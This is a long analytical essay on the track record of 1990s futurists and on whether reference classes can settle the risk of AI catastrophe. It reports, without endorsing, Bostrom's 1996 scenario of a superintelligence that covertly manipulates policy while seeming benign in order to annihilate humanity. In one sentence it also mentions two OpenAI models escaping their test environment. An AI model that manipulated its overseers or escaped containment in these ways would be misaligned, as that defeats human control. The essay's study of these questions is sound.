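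The finding about real dangers is much more useful here than the total of four false alarms. It shows that a sceptic's list of false alarms can include many real dangers, and nobody has checked taw's classes or Landau-Taylor's apocalypses as carefully. Hansen and Tickner left out every alarm that regulators ignored, including the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles vaccine and autism. Gray goo would be excluded for the same reason, yet a sceptic about AI would want to count ignored false alarms. The agency also chose its cases of real danger because people had neglected them, so comparing them with the four false alarms can't show which error is more common.

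Rather than dispute the count, the sceptic does better to argue that AI catastrophe belongs with forecasts of collapse, not with warnings about products. Tobacco killed a great many people, but it did not end civilisation. In the 2009 discussion, taw argued that forecasts of collapse had mostly been wrong even about the underlying trends. Population did grow and old oil fields did run down, but the forecasters had claimed far more. taw thought these errors mattered less than the fact that the predicted doom had hardly ever come.

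Believers in extinction risk reply that nobody could have survived to record an exception. taw thought this excuse worked only for disasters that kill either everyone or no one, and most disasters vary in size. If nuclear war had any considerable chance of destroying humanity, taw reasoned, the world should have seen limited nuclear wars, with millions dead, every couple of years. By this reasoning, the absence of small disasters is evidence against large ones.

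"Every couple of years" is an exaggeration, because wars two or three sizes below the largest need not be that much more frequent, but the principle is sound and a sceptic can apply it to AI. How much it proves there depends on whether smaller failures would precede a loss of control, and whether any have happened. In 2009, taw could rely on there being no examples. Since then, two OpenAI models have escaped from their test environment, which is a small failure of exactly this sort, though very far from millions of deaths.

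### No reference class, no number

The trouble with rival classes also arises outside AI. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes a 1949 passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called it "the problem of the reference class." People can usually manage despite it. Insurers, for example, get somewhat different figures for the same driver depending on which other drivers they use for comparison, and they still make a profit.

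The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the problem of choosing a reference class becomes unmanageable for human extinction from AI. They accept that no event has a single correct class and that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They treat car accidents as slightly more unique than coin tosses, a country's exit from the euro as more unique still, and extinction from AI as the most unique of the four. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps show whether superhuman AI is possible or whether people could keep control of it.

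A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. They can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computation superhuman AI would need from guesses about the human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether anyone could control such an AI.

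That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower ones from practised forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a policymaker could not use track records to decide whom to believe.

A forecaster who always gives the true probability will, on average, score only slightly better than one who does the same but never goes below a floor of 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor, ε = 0.01, affects only a fraction ε of the questions. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the better forecaster gains an average of about ε per question on that fraction, and so about ε² per question overall. Luck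 makes the scores vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1 per question. Averaging over N questions reduces the noise to √(0.1/N), which has to be well below ε² before the difference shows. That takes around 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The figure of a hundred million is based on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and most of the luck would cancel out. On otherwise identical assumptions, about a hundred thousand shared questions would then be enough under the logarithmic score, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. That project would be large but feasible, so a habit of exaggerating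 small risks is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. It is harder to answer their other point, that someone who is accurate about rare events in elections or insurance may have no special skill at judging extinction.

Professional forecasters have replied that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts. Calling a risk negligible is a forecast, and so is Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Giving a number lets others work out what the forecaster is committed to. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted attack that blacks out the American power grid at 1 per cent. If the blackout happens, that person cannot consistently raise the risk of extinction above one in ten thousand, because a 1 per cent chance of any higher risk would already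 exceed one in a million. If they expect that a blackout would make them put the risk much higher than that, their estimate of one in a million is too low.

Forecasters can also make useful predictions when the reference class is unclear. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. But this only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not object to forecasts about geopolitics or AI milestones. Events before the invasion kept giving forecasters reason to revise their estimates, whereas in the 2022 tournament hardly anyone changed their mind about extinction, even though participants were offered money for persuading others.

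If AI catastrophe has no reference class, sceptics can't use one either. They have to give up taw's success rate of zero, along with any low starting estimate based on the Extropians and Drexler's circle. Narayanan and Kapoor do not always hold themselves to this. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15 per cent estimate of doom optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high to be optimistic, which puts their own threshold near 0.015 per cent. They explain at length why forecasters may exaggerate the risk. For example, people who fear AI are more likely to join the field, and the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero to something that then happens. They don't discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk. One reader asked below the essay whether the uncertainty applied in both directions, and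 whether policies should also work well if the risk turned out to be high.

Their answer, in a footnote, is about the burden of proof. A liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want to restrict AI therefore have to justify a high estimate of the risk, while their opponents don't have to justify a low one. This is a serious argument about policy, especially about burdensome measures such as a ban on releasing models openly, but it is no reason to think the risk is small. Someone who relies on it can oppose a halt to AI development, but can't also cite the 1990s as proof that the danger is remote.

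### Which outside view?

David Manheim has competed as a "superforecaster", one of the most accurate participants in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. He accepts starting from the outside view, but sees a problem in how many outside views there are. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) asked how long Kim Jong-un was likely to live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's father reached 70 and his grandfather 82, while his brother died at 46. Dictators of small countries might be a better reference class. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Qaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme might be better still, but Kim is the only member of that class.

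Manheim argues that people choose a reference class according to what they think causes the outcome. A demographer looks at men of Kim's age, while a political scientist looks at regimes. Tesla's share price had spent 90 per cent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, but that range was no help when the price stood at $1,800. Someone who thinks share prices move at random will ignore past price levels and look at how much prices usually move. Manheim preferred to infer the market's expectations from option prices.

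On AI, Manheim guessed that Hanson would choose technologies that people had called revolutionary but that had not yet attracted much capital. A technology leaves that class once investors put enough money into it, whether or not they are right to. He thought Yudkowsky would choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent progress of computers. Manheim advised consulting several models, and added in the comments that in difficult fields, combining reference classes with an understanding of causes should work better than searching for the perfect class. One reader still wanted a rule for choosing and offered $100 to anyone who could find one by the end of the following year, but doubted that anyone would.

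Choosing the Extropians as a reference class for AI assumes that forecasts go wrong mainly because of who makes them and how they reason. Comparing AI with aircraft or the molecular assembler assumes that the state of the technology matters more. Deciding between these assumptions requires evidence about what the 1990s forecasters predicted, how they reached those predictions and what information they had, because no base rate can show which assumption is right.

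## What the 1990s futurists forecast and what happened

The futurists' hopes for nanotechnology, longer lives and settlements in space were largely unfulfilled. Their expectations about computing were often right, and most of their best-known dates for human-level AI have not yet arrived. A single accuracy figure for the whole movement would hide these differences. Even for one forecaster, Ray Kurzweil, estimates of accuracy range from 7 to 86 percent.

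### Dates in *Extropy*

In 1995, issue 15 of *Extropy* included a feature called "Future Forecasts". Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index to the magazine's seventeen issues, lists seven contributors: Drexler, Max More, the computer scientists Nick Szabo and Mark Miller, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonicist Stephen Bridge and a futurist who called himself FM-2030. They gave their best estimates of when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite biological lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would eat asteroids. Neither exists, so any contributor who expected one of them by 2026 was wrong. Forecasts with later dates may still prove right, though nobody is close to building the asteroid-eating machines.

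Three years after the feature appeared, Hanson complained that Drexler had shared his views on timing only in private. That complaint needs qualifying, because the feature, published in the movement's own magazine, included Drexler's dates for some technologies.

FM-2030, originally Fereidoun Esfandiary, named himself after the year he would turn 100, which he expected to live to see. He died in 2000. Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* describes the future he promoted in the 1970s and 1980s, in which solar and atomic power would make energy abundant, people would colonise Mars, robot workers would give everyone more leisure, and teleworking would let people earn a living from home. Teleworking is now ordinary. Solar power has become cheap but has not made energy abundant, and nobody has set foot on Mars.

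Some Extropians noticed early that their forecasts had a problem. In *PREDICTION*, a 1996 post to the mailing list, Sullivan used an old article by the science writer G. Harry Stine as a lesson in naive extrapolation. One illustration showed a couple dining in a bubble on the moon, with a view of a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf area. Stine had given no year for the lunar colony, which Sullivan called a "good move". Sullivan thought Stine might still be more right than wrong in outline, and recommended the article to anyone who liked to think about the singularity.

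In 2001 another member, Randy Smith, asked for volunteers to collect all the list's failed predictions about when some new technology would become available. He had tried to do it himself, but the archive's search was too slow. GBurch1 replied in *Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?* (2001) that he had written down some of his own forecasts three years earlier. Recording forecasts was a better habit than most movements have, but it did not produce the tally Smith wanted. People who discuss the Extropians' record now mostly cite the movement's best-known members, whose forecasts may have been bolder than those of the several thousand others who read the list.

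Some of the forecasts' boldness came from fiction. In *Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future*, More recalls the novels and television programmes of his teenage years, including dozens of books by Robert Heinlein, Robert Silverberg and Philip K. Dick, and singles out Vinge's novella *True Names* as one of the more accurate attempts to imagine the near future. Novelists have good reasons to think hard about what a technology would do to people, but much less reason to predict correctly when it will arrive.

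### Nanotechnology

Drexler's assemblers were supposed to deliver their benefits within a few decades of 1986, and four decades later nobody has built one. Hardly anyone who accepted the forecast in 1986 can have expected so little of it to exist in 2026, although a loyal reader could stretch "a few decades" to 2040.

Futurists were still making large promises in the mid-1990s. Pearson (1995), in *THE AGE OF MIRACLES?*, reported for the *Independent* that Drexler and Merkle expected nanotechnology to cure cancer and to make beef without cows. They told doubters that nobody had expected a man on the moon either. In November 1997 Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that practical applications "remain scarce", 38 years after the physicist Richard Feynman had proposed building things from individual atoms. Pescovitz thought even the most optimistic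 technophiles might find some of the images preposterous, such as cell-repair machines speeding through the blood, tiny memory chips that held a terabyte, and dirt turning into Caesar salad.

Two of these products have since appeared, and neither needed an assembler. A memory card the size of a fingernail now holds a terabyte because ordinary chipmaking steadily improved. Biologists have made beef without cows by growing muscle cells in culture. The nanotechnologists deserve some credit if their forecasts are graded only on whether the product exists. But Drexler's distinctive claim was that assemblers would make these products, and he deserves no credit for that so far.

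The circle also thought people might get little warning. Tom McKendree, writing in the Foresight Institute's newsletter, suspected that many researchers would wait for a demonstration of a single molecular machine part before joining the field. He thought this unwise because engineers could design many products on computers while they waited for an assembler, then start making all of them at once when it worked. The time between the first demonstration and large-scale use might then be too short for research organisations to respond, so he thought they should begin before that demonstration.

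Nobody can yet say whether McKendree was right about the speed, because the breakthrough he imagined hasn't happened. But his claim has been poor practical advice, since organisations that ignored it and waited have lost nothing. An argument for acting before the evidence appears can be correct, but people who follow it may also prepare indefinitely for something that isn't coming, and they can't tell from the argument alone which situation they are in.

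### Longer lives

Medical progress fell short of the futurists' expectations about as badly. In 1988 two contributors to *Cryonics* magazine, Mike Darwin and Steve Harris, forecast the medicine of 2008, and most of the advances they expected had not arrived by then. Darwin made these errors even though he knew the field and was a shrewd forecaster in other matters. In 1981, for example, he had foreseen a problem with Alcor's finances that took decades to become acute.

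Kurzweil gave more exact figures in a 2001 essay, writing that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life expectancy and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Anyone who benefited from that would, on average, have more years left at each birthday than at the one before. Luu checked the starting figure and found that life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and only 0.1 in longer-lived groups. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up as fewer people died unnaturally young, so it is very weak evidence of how long a healthy person in a rich country can live.

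Even if progress accelerates as Kurzweil expected, the forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure. For the annual gain in life expectancy to rise from half a year to a full year in a decade, it must double every ten years. At that pace, the American figure of 0.2 would take about 23 years to reach one, which moves the date from 2011 to 2024. The figure of 0.1 for longer-lived groups would take about 33 years, which moves it to 2034. The gains did not double, however. Luu found that life expectancy had grown roughly in a straight line since 1950 and that, if anything, its growth had slowed.

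By 2016 Kurzweil was predicting unbounded life expectancy by 2029, eighteen years later than the date he had given fifteen years before. He defended the general idea in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a review of his own record in The Kurzweil Library. He noted that life expectancy had risen from 23 a thousand years ago to nearly 80, and argued that medicine had now become an information technology, since the amount of genetic data had doubled every year and the cost of reading it had halved. He was right that sequencing a genome would become cheap, but wrong to assume that lifespans would grow at anything like the same rate.

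### One forecaster and four grades

Kurzweil attached dates to so many predictions that several people have tried to score them, with very different results. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated a claim that 115 of 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were "essentially correct", for an accuracy of 86 per cent. Luu scored the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, as it stood when Diamandis wrote, and found an accuracy of 7 per cent.

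Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Their verdicts on the forecasts for 2009 were split about evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead. But the volunteers judged more than half of the forecasts for 2019 strongly wrong, according to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

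Lenient treatment of dates explains little of the gap. The 12 "essentially correct" predictions were off by a year or two, and without them Kurzweil's figure falls only from 86 to 78 per cent. Most of the disagreement must be about whether the predicted thing happened at all. Many of these forecasts describe how people will live, so the grader must decide how common a device has to be for the forecast to count as correct. If a company sells a few thousand pairs of glasses that display captions for the deaf, one grader will say the prediction came true, and another will say it didn't because almost nobody wears them. Someone grading their own predictions will be tempted to choose the first reading every time. Luu calls this habit "rounding up" and found it in Kurzweil's data as well as in the claims made for his accuracy.

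Scores also depend on when someone grades the forecasts. Years after helping to grade the 2009 forecasts for Armstrong's post *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader commented there that speech recognition, captioning glasses and the use of translation apps in ordinary conversation had become real, though only within the previous few years. A strict grader would still mark these forecasts wrong because they missed their year. But they were wrong in a very different way from a forecast of unlimited lifespans, and a percentage score does not show that difference.

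The difficulty of the predictions matters too. The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in Luu's survey, 100 per cent, mostly from betting against other people's rash predictions. He earned it, but anyone can score highly by predicting that little will change. Kurzweil's predictions were harder, and a forecaster who is right half the time about things most people consider absurd gives them a lot of useful information, so his 2009 result in Armstrong's assessment is more impressive than it sounds. Armstrong's two grades deserve the most trust of the four because they combine the judgements of many people with no stake in the result.

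The results from Armstrong's volunteers also suggest why Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate further into the future. Armstrong had wondered beforehand whether an extra decade would let long-term trends outweigh short-term noise or just add more ways to be wrong. Errors compound when a forecaster extrapolates exponential growth. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to double in power every year, but it actually doubles every two years. The forecast is 32 times too high after ten years and about a thousand times too high after twenty.

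Kurzweil went further and expected the growth rate itself to keep rising. Luu traces this partly to a curve Kurzweil drew through the history of computer chips. One very old data point, from before silicon, bent the curve upwards. Kurzweil relied on the curve and missed that engineers in the industry already expected the fastest period to end soon, because smaller transistors were about to stop bringing the speed gains they once had. According to Luu, undergraduates were learning this at the time.

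The reader who returned to the grades pointed out a success that fits this diagnosis less well. Kurzweil had predicted that massively parallel neural networks would be in wide use. Most specialists in 1999 would have dismissed this, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the speech and translation software of the day, which used other methods. Kurzweil ignored the prevailing view of neural networks and was right, even though ignoring what chip engineers knew had led him to wrong forecasts about hardware. The reader thought his errors lay mainly in expecting hardware and biology to change too much, and that he had done much better on software.

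### When they expected human-level AI

The futurists' predictions about AI are the most relevant part of their record for judging AI forecasts. The most prominent futurists expected AI to take longer than their reputation suggests.

In *The Age of Robots*, written in 1993, Moravec expected computer power to increase a thousandfold during the 1990s, making possible robots with the senses and coordination of a reptile. Over the next half-century, further increases would allow robots that learned like mammals, then robots that modelled the world like primates, and finally robots that reasoned like people. This puts human-level reasoning at around 2040. The headline of a 1995 profile in *Wired*, preserved in Elon University's database of early predictions, gave the same date. It added that robots would then displace humanity as the dominant form of life, but that Moravec was not worried because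 "the Robots Will Love Us".

In a 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 1999, Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and he has kept that date since. Some members of the mailing lists, including the young Yudkowsky, expected it much sooner. Hal Finney, one of the more careful Extropians, remarked in 1997 that the singularity seemed to stay 20 to 30 years away no matter how much time passed.

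*How We're Predicting AI*, by Armstrong and Sotala, supports Finney's observation. They gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, some from the field's early decades. They argued that nobody should expect such predictions to be good, because the people making them had no feedback to learn from, and the data supported this. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and old ones that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of who made it or when. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala at Yudkowsky's institute, so some of the best evidence against the AI risk movement's forecasters came from within the movement.

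Kurzweil has kept his date for human-level AI at 2029, which was thirty years away in 1999 and is three years away now. He has postponed his date for unlimited lifespans by more years than have passed since he first gave it. These are among the best-known individual dates, and neither stayed a constant number of years away. If they had, they would be evidence only about the forecasters, not about the technology.

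At the end of 2026, the forecasts for 2029 and 2040 could still come true. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, though his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. Even Finney's receding horizon, if counted from when he described it, would fall between 2017 and 2027. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and write much of the world's new software, though they do not yet surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. These dates looked eccentric for most of the time since people proposed them, but they no longer do. The host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, says he used to find that era's timelines unrealistically optimistic, but recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful about rapid change.

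That does not vindicate the 1990s forecasters. Moravec and Kurzweil reached their dates in much the same way, by working out when computers would match an estimate of the brain's computing power, so if both turn out roughly right, it should count as one success, not two. Kurzweil also used the same style of extrapolation to forecast lifespans, and it failed. Moravec got the order of events wrong. He expected machines to acquire the physical competence of a reptile first and human reasoning last, but AI learned to write essays and prove theorems while household robots still struggled with laundry. His mistake is odder because he had pointed out in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than to give them the skills of a one-year-old.

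Even a correct date for human-level AI would leave open whether such machines would displace humanity, let alone love it.

### What they got right

The Extropians' clearest success is digital money. Two years after Finney's article on electronic cash, *Extropy* gave most of issue 15 to the subject. *Digital Cash*, a history of the idea, describes the mocked-up banknote on the cover and how the Extropians' interest grew. David Chaum, the cryptographer who pioneered electronic cash, had cared mainly about privacy, but some Extropians began to ask whether private digital currencies could compete with government currencies. Issue 15 included an article by More on Friedrich Hayek's proposal to let private firms issue money. The blog post *Introduction to Digital Cash* (2009) recalls Mark Grant's contribution, which warned early that anonymous digital cash would bring a struggle with law enforcement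 and national governments.

Bitcoin appeared in January 2009, and that struggle has gone on ever since. Finney was among its first users. He, Szabo and Wei Dai, another subscriber to the Extropians list, are the people outsiders most often suspect of inventing it under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Szabo had also described "smart contracts" in issue 16. These are agreements that software carries out automatically, and they now run on several cryptocurrency networks. The larger hope has not come true, since nearly everyone still uses government money for nearly everything.

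The people who forecast digital cash were cryptographers and programmers, and some of them went on to build it. They knew the subject and could work on it at home, without a laboratory or a regulator's approval. Hanson also helped to develop what he had written about. In *Extropy* he described "idea futures", markets in which people would bet on disputed questions, and he then spent years working on them. People now stake large sums on such markets. Hardly anyone on the list was in a position to do the same for assemblers or ageing, where the forecasts failed.

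The magazine also gave neural networks serious coverage when they were far from the centre of AI research. Simon Levy wrote a seven-part series on neural computing that ran from issue 4 to issue 13, and issue 16 had pieces on intelligent assistants and on software that would filter information for its users. This coverage earns less credit than the magazine's writing on digital cash, because it explained a technology rather than forecasting its success. Still, *Extropy*'s readers in the early 1990s learned about the method behind today's AI long before most of the public did.

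The Extropians were also right to doubt some of their contemporaries' fears. They published the economist Julian Simon on the "abstractions that lead to scares about population and resources" when many educated people still expected shortages to cripple the world economy. Sceptics who cite the failed predictions of mass starvation against today's AI warnings agree with the Extropians about population and resources.

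### How other long-range forecasters did

Judging whether this record is unusually bad requires comparing it with the records of other people who made forecasts decades ahead. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), the favourable Cold Takes review of science-fiction writers, drew on work by Arb, a small consultancy. Arb's researchers collected 475 documents, about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and extracted the predictions using software and their own reading. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally supplied one by assuming an average time horizon. It also offered five dollars for each correction that changed an entry in its spreadsheet.

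Readers soon disputed the grades. Arb marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 forecast that people would have space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". He was right if space travel means a person in space, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, but wrong if it means ordinary people taking trips. Both readings are reasonable, so a forecast's grade can depend on how the grader interprets one ambiguous term.

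Professional forecasters in the 1960s had the same trouble. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Decades later Richard Albright asked a panel of experts which had come about. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's account of his review, the panellists differed greatly over how many had. They gave high marks to the many uses of lasers and the lowest marks to human hibernation, whether for short periods or for months or years. Nuclear explosives for mining and cheap defences against ballistic missiles scored only slightly higher than hibernation.

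Albright's panel also judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener had called all hundred innovations very likely, so they were overconfident, but much less so about computing. The volunteer noticed the same pattern in Kurzweil's predictions, and it also appears in *Extropy*. Albright published in 2002, long before anyone had reason to choose the categories to suit AI forecasters. This weakens the suspicion that they singled out computing afterwards, as taw narrowed the class of new worlds to exclude the industrial revolution.

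The futurists' record on computing applies to only some of what people now predict about AI. Even if they are right about the software, people who expect AI to cure ageing or rebuild the physical economy within a few years are making forecasts in fields where the futurists did badly.

Mullins's report on more than 400 long-range forecasts gives another reason to think the Extropians' errors were partly specific to them. Every forecasting method in the sample did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts that extended trends did better than expert opinion. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. How far ahead a forecast looked made no clear difference to its accuracy, unlike in Kurzweil's case. Most importantly, the forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early, whereas the 1990s futurists were nearly always too early when they missed a date for nanotechnology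 or medicine. That looks like a bias of people who badly wanted the technology, and others who forecast decades ahead may not share it.

Sorted by field, the main forecasts and their outcomes look like this at the end of 2026:

| Field | What the futurists expected | What has happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Assemblers and their benefits within a few decades of 1986 | Nobody has built an assembler; some of the promised products came by other routes | Much too early |
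| Life extension | Life expectancy rising by more than a year every year, by 2011 and later by 2029 | Slow gains, with no sign of acceleration | Much too early |
| Space | Colonies on Mars, self-reproducing asteroid eaters | Small crews in Earth orbit | Much too early |
| Computing | Digital cash, telework, machine translation, speech recognition | All in wide use | Often right, sometimes a decade early |
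| AI | Human-level or superhuman AI by 2029 (Kurzweil), 2030 at the latest (Vinge) or 2040 (Moravec) | Expert-level work in mathematics and programming; physical skills lag behind | Still open |

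## Shared people, forums and bundled beliefs

Several people from the 1990s circles are still arguing about AI, and critics treat that continuity as a reason for distrust. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train large models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a letter that brought fears of AI catastrophe to a wide audience. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, responded with a history of the community that grew up around Yudkowsky. Duncan accuses it of abusive experiments and race science, among other things, and thinks the history matters because its alumni now want the public to trust them on AI. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, attributed the publicity to what looked like a coordinated effort by "TESCREAL" people. The acronym covers seven movements that Torres regards as one family, starting with transhumanism and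 Extropianism.

Bad conduct is a good reason to keep people away from power, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Coordinated publicity changes how many people hear a warning, not whether it is true. The link between 1990s futurist communities and today's AI risk camps matters to the comparison if the people who belonged to both kept the habits that led to their earlier bad forecasts, or if everyone who now worries about AI got the idea from them.

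### Six people who carried over

| Person | Place in the 1990s circles | Position on AI since |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians list, then the Singularity Institute | Superhuman AI built with present methods will kill everyone |
| Nick Bostrom | Extropians list, as a philosopher at the London School of Economics | Did most, with Yudkowsky, to develop and spread the case for worrying about AI |
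| Robin Hanson | Extropians list and *Extropy* | Doubts that one AI will suddenly take over, but wants some people working on the possibility |
| Anders Sandberg | Extropians list | Studies risks to humanity's survival; argued against Yudkowsky's position in 2026 |
| K. Eric Drexler | Molecular nanotechnology and the Foresight Institute | Rejects one of the arguments that Yudkowsky has used for expecting dangerous AI |
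| Max More | Founder of *Extropy* | Doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and stresses the cost of doing without advanced AI |

These people's ties went beyond the mailing list they shared when they were young. Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Drexler later worked and Hanson was a research associate. They have had thirty years to persuade one another, and they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

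### Arguments about dangerous AI in 1996 and 1998

Much of today's debate was already under way on the Extropians list. In August 1996 a member named David Musick wrote that he saw no reason to suppose humans would keep control of advanced AI past a certain point. Hanson (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, expected legal and military deterrence to work on a machine as it does on a person. He wrote that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps its kin.

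Bostrom thought this underestimated the machine. He asked the list to imagine an AI a million times faster than a human brain. In a few years it could learn far more psychology than people knew, then shift attitudes and policy through suggestions that seemed very reasonable, while appearing decent and concerned for human welfare. The amount of manipulation it needed would depend on how close the world already was to disaster. He mentioned a deadly virus produced by accident in medical research and an incident that inflamed hatred between China and the United States. He concluded that a single malicious superintelligence could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

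Three people answered the same day. Hanson at first granted the case of one hostile superintelligence, but he continued for years to doubt that there would be only one. Clemmensen (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, thought Bostrom was too cautious. He expected destruction to take only weeks, because an AI could add computing power to itself and use the extra intelligence to find further improvements.

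Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, accepted that a superintelligence could destroy civilisation but doubted that it would want to. He argued that most projects go better with human cooperation, so the machine's other aims would outweigh a wish to destroy humanity, much as the desire for money or sex usually outweighs bloodlust in people. He admitted that he might be "an ostrich about this" and asked for solid counterarguments.

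In the 1996 thread, Bostrom suggested that later AIs might inherit the values of whoever built the first one. He also suggested that all intelligent beings might come to see that annihilating humans was for the best, and wondered whether people should then let it happen. Hanson's police would be useless in either case, since the machines would share the same values. In *Posthuman mind control*, a post from about 1999, Bostrom described AIs that were indifferent to human welfare and wiped people out while taking their resources. That answers part of Forste's argument, because such an AI needs no wish to destroy anyone. It leaves open whether the AI would gain more from humans' cooperation than from taking their resources, and people who debate AI risk today still disagree about that.

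By December 1998 members were discussing what researchers now call alignment, the problem of giving an AI values that make it safe. Yudkowsky (1998), the optimist, wrote that if something really was the moral thing to do, superintelligences would follow the same reasoning and do it. If morality did not bind them, humanity had "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out short of trying. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Bostrom (1998) thought a superintelligence could work out what people meant by "good", but that its builders would still have to give it the right values. When another member objected that nobody can outsmart a vastly more intelligent being, Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, agreed that coercion would fail and proposed choosing the machines' values so that they "wouldn't *want* to hurt us".

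Bostrom claimed that a certain kind of machine, if it existed and were malicious, could destroy humanity. He gave no date for it, so the posts are not failed forecasts, though a sceptic can fairly complain that people were making these arguments long before they had any evidence from working systems. People on the list also disagreed about the danger. In 1998, the person who later became the best-known pessimist argued there that intelligence would bring morality with it.

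In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky later called that view an embarrassing error and blamed it on having treated morality as mysterious. He changed his mind about AI between 2000 and 2003 while remaining in the same circle, so belonging to it evidently did not determine what a person thought about the danger.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

The best evidence that a habit carried over concerns Yudkowsky. In 2022 he frightened many readers by writing that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, set aside the arguments for that view and asked how much weight people should give to the fact that Yudkowsky held it. He concluded that they should give Yudkowsky's view no more weight than that of anyone else who was clever and had thought about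 AI risk for a long time.

Garfinkel's first example is the closest match to the present. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", three years before the date he believed Drexler was giving. He thought that the technology would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that deliberate misuse was virtually certain. He saw building a superintelligence first as humanity's hope. As Garfinkel understands it, this race was a substantial part of why the Singularity Institute was founded.

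The second example is the institute's own 2001 forecast that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, whose documentation said it would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Flare never caught on, and the small team never came close to building such an AI.

Garfinkel's third example comes from Yudkowsky's long debate with Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with a few deep insights and very little computing power would write an AI in its basement that was clever enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky allowed that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week,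 though only at the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel dates this picture to 2008, when the two men began arguing on a blog, but the phrase he quotes, "a brain in a box in a basement", comes from their live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints that debate with the earlier posts.

At that debate, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights. He argued that the human brain has a fairly simple design, and that a small change to a chimpanzee's brain had been enough to produce science. Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from the many things it has learned. He compared a mind to New York. Hardly anyone would move to a better-designed city built in the desert, he said, because most of what makes a city good is the people already in it and what they do.

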